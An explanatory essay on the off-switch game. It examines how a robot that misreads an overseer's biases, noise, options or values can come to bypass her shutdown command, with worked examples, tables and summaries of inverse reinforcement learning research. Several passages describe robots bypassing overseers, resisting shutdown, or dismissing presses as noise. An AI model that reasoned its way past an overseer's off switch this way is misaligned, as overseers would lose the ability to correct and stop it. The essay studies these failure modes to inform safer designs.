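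*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options, each of which succeeds or fails with an unknown probability. In one version, a fixed bias makes her misperceive some successes or failures at a constant rate. The paper proves that her choices have exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose options have different success rates from hers.

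Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and a user mistakes half of all successes for failures. She behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed 40% and 20% of the time. In simulations of up to 800 choices, the best methods tested for telling such users apart were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. An observer that also saw the real outcomes could tell them apart, which is why cases with known answers are useful.

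The result changes if the user's bias depends on what she already believes. Biechy and colleagues give her a strong confirmation bias, so that she tends to perceive a failure as a success when she expects success. The observer then makes her favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives it up, while the biased user keeps choosing it. The simulated test separated the two almost completely after 16 forced failures, or after 27 rounds if the user remained free to choose. The same test can reveal nothing about a fixed bias, for example when the user sometimes mistakes successes for failures but always recognises a failure.

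Biechy and colleagues did not test people, and they say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use. They also want to prohibit fabricated outcomes and limit such tests to low-stakes settings where people have agreed to take part. Whether observation alone can reveal a confirmation bias remains an open question.

For an off switch, a milder experiment is to try both interfaces with the same person, which can measure a preference for the default. With a default bonus of c, the overseer allows an action with probability Φ((U + c)/τ) if the robot runs unless stopped, and Φ((U − c)/τ) if it waits for approval. Suppose she allows the same kind of action 93% of the time under the first interface and 31% under the second. Then (U + c)/τ is about 1.5 and (U − c)/τ is about −0.5. Their average, U/τ, is about 0.5, so the action is good. Half their difference, c/τ, is about 1,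 so the bonus is about as large as her noise τ.

This calculation doesn't need a proposal whose value is already known, because changing the interface reverses the bias and leaves U unchanged. It is valid only if an action's value doesn't depend on the default. It also counts any error that stays the same under both interfaces, such as a general distrust of robots, as part of U.

### Errors and preferences

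Even if a robot could measure an overseer's loss aversion exactly, it would still need to know whether that aversion was a mistake. The earlier gamble with a 65% chance of success is worth +3 if a loss matters as much as an equal gain, but about −1.4 if losses really matter 2.25 times as much to her. In the second case she is right to press, and the robot has no bias to correct.

There are good reasons to count some loss aversion as a preference. A loss may upset the overseer more than an equal gain would please her, and that distress is part of the outcome for her. The loss can also have consequences that the robot's list of gains and losses omits, such as a missed rent payment. Attachment to the status quo can be equally sensible, since other people may have planned around it and a new arrangement takes effort to learn.

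The case for calling it an error is stronger when her answer depends on something she considers irrelevant. The loss-averse overseer described earlier would refuse to let the robot begin a task at certain odds, yet let it finish the task at worse odds. She might also refuse the 65% gamble each time the robot proposes it, but accept 100 such gambles as a package, since the chance of losing overall is well under 1%. At least one of those answers must misrepresent what she wants, unless she cares about individual losses as well as the total.

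A preference for the default is easier to call an error than loss aversion is, because few people would defend valuing an action differently depending on which button they must press. But an overseer may choose the default because she takes it as advice from designers who know more than she does, which isn't a bias if the advice is good.

People don't always agree about such cases, even on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about risky choices. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An overseer's considered opinion is better evidence of her values than a hurried press, but it may depend on who explained the problem to her.

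The robot's decision can depend heavily on this judgement. Let q be the probability that her extra weight on losses is a mistake, and measure both possible values of the action in units of gain. Ignoring her press is worth 3q − 1.4(1 − q) on average, which is positive when q exceeds about 32%. The robot could therefore have a reason to bypass her even if it thought her loss aversion was probably a genuine preference. It can't learn q from her presses, because they are the same whether or not she is mistaken, so q has to come from the designer's assumptions.

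In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. A designer who wants to avoid that could ask overseers, before any real proposal is at stake, which of their tendencies they would want a robot to correct. An overseer might want the robot to correct for the default's influence on her but not for her caution about losses.

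## What happens when the robot mistakes bias for noise

A robot that cannot infer an overseer's bias from her button presses has to make an assumption about it, usually that her errors are random and centred on the right answer. If that assumption is false, watching her for longer can make the robot more confident of a wrong conclusion. The two-parameter model is enough to work out what happens.

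### Two wrong conclusions

Suppose the noise τ is 1, and the robot knows this but assumes the threshold shift b is 0. It repeatedly proposes one kind of action, and every action of that kind has the same value U.

An over-cautious overseer with b = 2 reviews actions worth +1. She allows them with probability Φ(1 − 2), or 16%, and presses the switch the other 84% of the time. An unbiased overseer would press it just as often if the actions were worth −1. The robot therefore becomes certain that they are worth −1 and stops proposing them.

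An over-permissive overseer with b = −2 reviews actions worth −1 and allows 84% of them. The robot becomes certain that the actions are worth +1, so it has nothing more to learn from her. When she occasionally presses the off switch, which is the correct decision, the robot attributes it to noise. It calculates that deferring to her is worth 0.84 and bypassing her is worth 1, so it bypasses her.

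| Overseer | True U | Robot's estimate | Robot's choice | Actual value of that choice | Actual value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-cautious (b = 2) | +1 | −1 | Switches itself off | 0 | 0.16 |
| Over-permissive (b = −2) | −1 | +1 | Bypasses her | −1 | −0.84 |

A robot that knew b would make the opposite choice in each row. Under the permissive overseer, it would switch itself off, which is better for her and keeps her in control. Under the over-cautious overseer, it would become certain that the actions are good and would bypass her. Bypassing her serves her interests in the model, but it also means that a robot that understands her bias better can be less willing to accept shutdown.

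In general, the robot's estimate of an action's true value U settles at U − b, so it gets the sign wrong when U lies between 0 and b. The loss from each mistake is less than the size of b, so a small bias does little damage unless the decision recurs often.

Changing the assumed amount of noise does not correct the sign of the robot's estimate. If the robot assumed τ was 3 in the first example, it would learn less from each press, but after enough presses it would settle on −3 instead of −1. Horter and colleagues alter the assumed level of rationality to reduce bias in the training of language models. For an off switch, this could help if the robot knew which of the overseer's decisions to discount, but a uniform change would only make it reach the wrong conclusion more slowly.

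The robot can also act on the mistake long before it is certain. Suppose it starts out thinking its actions are equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and considers only the current decision. Each permission multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by 5.3, and each press divides them by the same amount. Once permissions outnumber presses by two, the robot puts the chance that the actions are good at 97% and bypasses her. With the permissive overseer and actions worth −1, it bypasses her in 97% of runs and switches itself off in the rest. A run lasts 2.7 proposals on average. Once the robot bypasses her, it makes no more proposals, so only the harm itself could reveal the error.

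The robot does much better if it recognises that actions of the same kind differ in value. Suppose the harmful actions average −1 with a standard deviation of 2, and the robot knows the standard deviation but not the average. The permissive overseer now allows 67% of them, and the robot wrongly concludes that they average +1. It still has a reason to consult her about each action, because it calculates Δ as 0.32. Deferring is actually worth −0.03 on average, compared with −1 for bypassing her, so the robot avoids nearly all of the harm even with the same wrong estimate. It would start to bypass her only if the standard deviation fell below about 1.07.

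### When over-trust looks like approval

If an overseer approves 90% of proposals without checking them, Δ is 0.4 for a robot with G = 8 and L = 4, so a robot that knows she does this still defers. Problems arise when the robot mistakes her approvals for considered judgements.

In that example, 80% of the actions are worth +10 and the rest are worth −20. The overseer approves the 90% she doesn't check and four fifths of the 10% she does, or 98% in all. Suppose the robot assumes that she checks everything but slips at random 2% of the time. Under that assumption, she would approve exactly 98% if every action were good. The robot concludes that there are no harmful actions and that all of her presses were slips, so it bypasses her. The expected harm rises from 3.6 to 4, because she no longer catches the harmful actions she would have checked.

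If the robot instead took her to be infallible, it would conclude that 2% of the actions are harmful, estimate Δ at 0.4, and keep asking. It can dismiss her presses only because it assumes she makes random errors. A system that expects people to slip 3% of the time could misread Anthropic's figure of 97% approval for its coding agent in the same way, by treating the other 3% as mistakes.

### Simulated humans with known biases

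Chan and colleagues measured how much an observer loses by treating biased people as noisy. They used inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone values from her behavior. They represented each bias as a change to one part of the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation as the immediate reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of the situation that follows.

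| Part of the equation | What the simulated human does instead |
|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Picks better actions more often, with some randomness |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Overestimates her control, or is too optimistic or pessimistic |
| Rewards | Perceives gains and losses unequally, as in prospect theory |
| Adding rewards over time | Cares mainly about the single most intense moment |
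| Discounting | Plans only a few steps ahead, or discounts the future too heavily |

In the simulation, the experimenter knows the true values and can check the inferred ones against them. With real people, according to the paper, any method of finding the true values already depends on assumptions about bias.

The main experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations carried rewards, and each reward could take four values, which made 64 possible sets. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated exactly how probable each set was. Its score depended on the probability it gave to the true set.

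When the observer treated every human as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had kept its initial beliefs. This can happen because misinterpreted evidence shifts probability from the truth to something false. In one grid, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because the larger one is beyond her planning horizon. An observer that assumes noise concludes that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

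Knowing which bias the human had was often enough, even when the observer assumed the wrong strength. An observer that mistook one form of short-sightedness for the other, such as a short horizon for a low discount factor, also did better than one that made the Boltzmann assumption. In the off-switch example, knowing the direction of the bias is not enough. If the robot knows that the overseer is over-cautious but takes b to be 0.5 when it is really 2, it estimates the actions' value at −0.5 and still concludes that they are harmful. It gets the sign right only if it assumes a b above 1.

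Ignoring bias looks much more harmful in Chan and colleagues' results than in those of Shah and colleagues. Shah and colleagues' exact planning program could score well just by identifying the best square, whereas Chan and colleagues scored the probability given to the exact set of true values. A shutdown decision requires only the sign of U, which is closer to the first measure, but a threshold shift can reverse that sign.

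Chan and colleagues also found that an observer can learn more from a biased agent than from a perfectly rational one, if the observer models the bias correctly. In the random problems, this held for every type of bias except loss aversion, but only at the most informative strength of each. Other strengths often made inference worse. Strong optimism was the most informative bias.

A bias can be informative because it can make behaviour depend on values, as it did for the merging drivers described earlier, whose behaviour varied with their values only if they were short-sighted. The observer gained about half the information it needed to identify the drivers' preferences when they planned three steps ahead, and almost none when they planned seven.

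Noise can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational overseer always allows actions worth +1 and actions worth +3, so her decisions show only that both are good. An overseer with τ = 2 allows the +1 actions 69% of the time and the +3 actions 93% of the time, and a robot that knows τ can use these rates to work out how much better the +3 actions are. Some researchers, including Chan and colleagues, use β for rationality, the reverse of its meaning here.

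### A press is more than information

The advantage of modelling a bias correctly carries over only partly to an off switch. A demonstration is just data, which the robot can reinterpret before it does anything. An overseer's decision about the off switch is also data, but pressing the switch stops the robot, and giving permission lets it go ahead, before the robot has worked out what the decision meant.

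Suppose the over-cautious overseer with b = 2 and τ = 1 decides on 100 actions worth +1 each. She blocks about 84 of them. A robot that knows her bias can conclude from her presses that the actions are good, but if it respects those presses, it still obtains only about 16 of the possible 100. It can use what it has learned only in later decisions.

Bypassing her is one way to use the knowledge later, but two others leave the switch working. If her caution comes from a preference for the default, the designers could let the robot run unless she stops it. That would change b from 2 to −2, and she would allow 99.9% of these actions. The robot could also tell her how many similar proposals she has refused and ask whether she meant to.

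A robot can correct for a permissive overseer more easily than for an over-cautious one. If it knows the overseer is permissive, it can decline the harmful actions she allows, which avoids a loss of 0.84 per action and leaves her in full control. To recover the 0.84 per action that an over-cautious overseer gives up, the robot would have to act against her decision or get her to change it.

Designers could therefore let the robot use its model of the overseer's bias to decline actions she would allow, but never to carry out actions she blocks. This one-sided rule can make the robot reject good actions. If the overseer is unbiased but the robot takes b to be −2, it will judge actions worth +1 to be worth −1 and give up the 0.84 it could have gained by asking. But the same mistake can never lead the robot to carry out an action she has blocked.

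Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act irrationally, for example short-sightedly, when they demonstrate behaviour to a robot, because the robot could then learn more from them. That may suit demonstrations in a simulator, which only provide data, but an overseer's decisions take effect, so an overseer trained to be short-sighted would let real harms through.

### Which errors a model can tolerate

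The experiments show what can go wrong in particular problems. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyses mathematically, and more generally, how far a person can depart from a robot's model before the robot's conclusions fail. It examines three standard models. The first assumes that people always choose optimally, and no error in that assumption is safe. The second is the Boltzmann model. The third, causal entropy maximisation, assumes that people seek reward while keeping their behaviour as random as they can.

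Skalse and Abate show that an observer who uses the Boltzmann model will identify the best course of action, given unlimited data, if the person's most frequent choice in every situation is the best one. Her mistakes may otherwise follow any pattern. The theorem also assumes that she takes every action at least occasionally, although Skalse and Abate think most sensible methods could do without this assumption.

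For an off switch, the condition is that the overseer must allow good actions more than half of the time and harmful ones less than half of the time. If she does, the robot will eventually get the sign of U right, even if her errors look nothing like the Boltzmann curve. The over-cautious overseer with b = 2 breaks the condition for actions worth between 0 and 2. So does an overseer who approves more than half of all harmful proposals without checking them. Anthropic's paid testers, as a group, fell far short of the condition, refusing a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

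A robot that chooses among several plans may need to know not only the sign but also which of two flawed plans is less bad. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model preserves the full ranking of plans only if the person is Boltzmann-rational and the observer makes no error except in the noise level. The third model similarly tolerates error only in its own randomness setting. None of the three models is guaranteed to identify even the best plan if the observer has the wrong discount factor.

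*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives one discouraging and one encouraging result about how large the mistake becomes. Both concern the distance between the person's actual behaviour and the behaviour the robot's model predicts, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is 0 when the model predicts the person's choices perfectly, and it grows as her actual choices become less likely under the model. In the example with b = 2, the robot's model gives the actions worth +1 an 84% chance of approval, but she allows them 16% of the time, so the divergence is about 1.1.

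The discouraging result is that an arbitrarily small divergence can produce a large error in the inferred values. For any set of observed choices, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true values are so far from the inferred ones that the squared error exceeds half its maximum. The construction changes her probabilities at exactly the actions the observer happened to see, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice. It also requires continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice between pressing and not pressing.

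The encouraging result sets a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/k) × average divergence,

where k is a constant that measures how sharply the probability of a choice responds to the person's values. Halving the divergence then halves the limit on the error. The condition behind this is strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some reward grows, it may not become more attractive again as the reward grows further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a navigation problem in which the condition fails, and they warn that relying on the limit in such a case could lead to catastrophic errors that nobody notices.

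The researchers tested the idea on simulated people with several biases, including short-sightedness, and on data from ten people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft. The players failed to allow for gravity and often crashed. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled players, then gave the observer a series of models ranging from near-perfect piloting to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred landing site. This supports the view that inference improves gradually as the model of the human improves. But the experiment used one game and treated the imitation as the true human, so it did not test whether the imitation captured each player's own errors.

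### Two results about discounting

Hong and colleagues apply their limit to short-sightedness, which they represent as a discount factor that is too low. If the observer assumes a factor d and the person's real factor is d′, then

average divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × R × |d − d′| / ((1 − d)(1 − d′)),

where R is the largest possible reward in one step. As d′ approaches d, the limit falls to zero. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove what looks like the opposite. They measure the distance between two sets of values by how differently they rank all possible plans, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the reverse. Two unrelated sets of values are about 0.5 apart. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount at all, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible.

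An example in the style of their proof shows how both can be true. Suppose an action gains 895 now and loses 1,000 one period later, and the right discount factor is 0.90. The action is worth 895 − 900 = −5. An overseer whose factor is 0.89 values it at 895 − 890 = +5 and allows it, and a robot that assumes her factor is 0.90 concludes that the action is good. If the action instead gained 4 now and lost 10 later, its true value would again be −5, but she would value it at −4.9 and press the off switch.

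Her error is always the gap between the two factors times the later loss. Hong and colleagues cap rewards, so the error shrinks as the gap does. Skalse and Abate allow the later loss to be arbitrarily large relative to the action's net value, so even a tiny gap can reverse the ranking. For an off switch, the dangerous actions are those whose large gains and losses nearly cancel and arrive at different times. An action with a small net value is much safer to judge when its gains and losses are also small.

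Skalse and Abate object that the earlier paper measures how far apart the numbers in two reward functions are, even though two functions can have almost the same numbers and rank every plan in reverse, for instance if one gives a plan +0.01 and the other gives it −0.01. They also object that the paper assumes only one set of values fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that it leaves largely open when log-concavity holds. These are fair criticisms of the theorem, although the choice of measure matters less for a single shutdown decision. Mistaking −0.01 for +0.01 reverses the ranking of acting and switching off, but acting on the mistake loses only 0.01.

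The limit for short-sightedness is also loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of up to 3.6, more than three times that of the overseer who pressed for 84% of good actions. With factors of 0.99 and 0.98, also 0.01 apart, it allows up to 200. The theorem shows that the error disappears as the model becomes exact, but it guarantees little about the error when the model is only close.

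A designer can sometimes avoid the negative result by ruling out the dangerous cases in advance. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof requires pairs of reward functions that look the same under one discount factor and very different under another. If the robot knows that all of an action's effects arrive together, or that no later loss exceeds a modest amount, it can rule out many of those pairs. The restriction must still allow the overseer's true values, because excluding them would introduce a new error.

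### Choices that the overseer never had

A robot can also misread an overseer because it is wrong about her options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

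Simulations in small grids compared a robot that knew the simulated person's options with one that assumed the wrong set. At least half of the time, the mistake caused no loss because the robot chose the same route anyway. The average loss depended on how the real and assumed options overlapped. It was highest, at 2.06, when the best option was one that the robot wrongly assumed the person had, and she also had options that the robot did not know about. It was 0.23 when the robot only assumed extra options, although a few extreme cases account for much of the difference. In those cases, the person's choice was the worst of the options that the robot assumed she had, so it concluded that she wanted the opposite of what she actually wanted.

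Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume the overseer has too many options rather than too few. That advice can fail for an off switch, where there are only two. If the overseer has left the room, or the prompt never appeared on her screen, she can only let a robot that runs unless stopped continue. If the robot assumes she could have pressed the switch, it treats each silence as approval, even of harmful actions. A record of whether she saw the proposal and could reach the switch in time would prevent this mistake.

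### When the truth is missing from the robot's list

The robot may be wrong about how valuable an action could be, as well as about the overseer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) constructs scenarios in which errors in the range of values a robot considers remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the broader model from which the off-switch game comes. A shutdown command influences such a robot only because it gives the robot evidence about which actions are valuable. If a programming error has excluded the true values from the range the robot considers, the command cannot help the robot find them.

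Suppose that in the off-switch game, a developer forgot to include privacy among the things that matter, so the robot believes that an action must be worth either +1 or +3. Counting privacy, the action is worth −20, and the overseer presses the off switch. The robot doesn't consider a negative value possible, so it attributes the press to noise. Whatever probabilities it gives to +1 and +3, it concludes that she can only prevent something good and that it should bypass her.

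Freedman and colleagues note that a robot has good grounds to fall back on some safe behaviour when it sees a choice it had thought impossible. A robot that expected a rational overseer would see such a choice here, but a robot using the Boltzmann model would not, because under that model any press is possible.

The robot can still detect its mistake from the pattern of presses. With τ = 1 and b = 0, an overseer should press at most 16% of the time if every action is worth at least +1. If she presses for nine or more of ten proposals, the robot should doubt its model, which gives that result a probability of about one in two million. No test of this kind would expose the mistake in the opening example, because the robot's wrong model fits the presses perfectly: an overseer with b = 2 presses for actions worth +1 exactly as often as the robot expects for actions worth −1.

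Carey argues that obedience to shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small component that engineers can verify, so that the robot would still obey if other parts of its model were wrong. Milli and colleagues reached a compatible view in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They found that a robot can serve an imperfect person better by sometimes disobeying her, but suggested that it should err on the side of obedience because its model of her may be wrong.

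### Rules for a whole range of overseers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested looking for robot policies that work against a whole class of human policies. We can test this idea with the formula for Δ. Suppose the robot has μ = 1, σ = 2 and τ = 1, and knows only that b lies between −2 and 2. Deferring is worth between 0.97 and 1.32, depending on b, while bypassing the overseer is always worth 1.

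One natural rule is to choose the option with the best guaranteed value. Bypassing her guarantees 1, while letting her judge guarantees only 0.97, so a robot following this rule bypasses her. It gives up her oversight and a possible gain of as much as 0.32 to avoid a possible loss of 0.03. A worst-case rule about human error tends to favour leaving the human out, because her errors cannot affect an action she never judges.

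This rule accounts for errors in the robot's model of the overseer but not in its estimate of the action's value. A designer can account for both. Suppose the action's average value might be either +1 or −1.

| True average value | b | Defer | Bypass | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | 1.20 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 1.32 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 | 2 | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.03 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.32 | −1 | 0 |
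| −1 | 2 | 0.20 | −1 | 0 |

Switching off is now the option with the best guaranteed value, because deferring could lose 0.03. A robot that chooses by guaranteed value therefore never acts, and it gives up as much as 1.32 to avoid that small loss.

A better rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the best one in the same row and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The rule picks deferring, which never falls short by more than 0.03, while each of the other options can fall short by 1.32. It would still pick deferring if b could be any number, because an overseer who blocks everything or allows everything makes deferring fall short by at most 1. Even then, it would pick deferring with a penalty for asking of up to 0.16.

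But the result depends on how much error the designer allows for in the robot's own estimate. If the designer allows only that the average might be −0.1 instead of +1, and sets no limit on b, the robot bypasses the overseer under the same rule. If b is limited to between −2 and 2, the robot defers again. The designer therefore has to decide both how wrong the robot's estimate might be and how biased the overseer might be, and can't get either number from the overseer's presses alone.

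The class of overseers also has to exclude anyone who does the opposite of what she values. Every overseer in the table is more likely to allow an action the better it is. If the class included someone who does the opposite, deferring could be worse than anything in the table, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows that observation cannot rule her out. With evidence from test proposals, a designer can give the robot a range for b instead of the single value of 0 that the noise model assumes.
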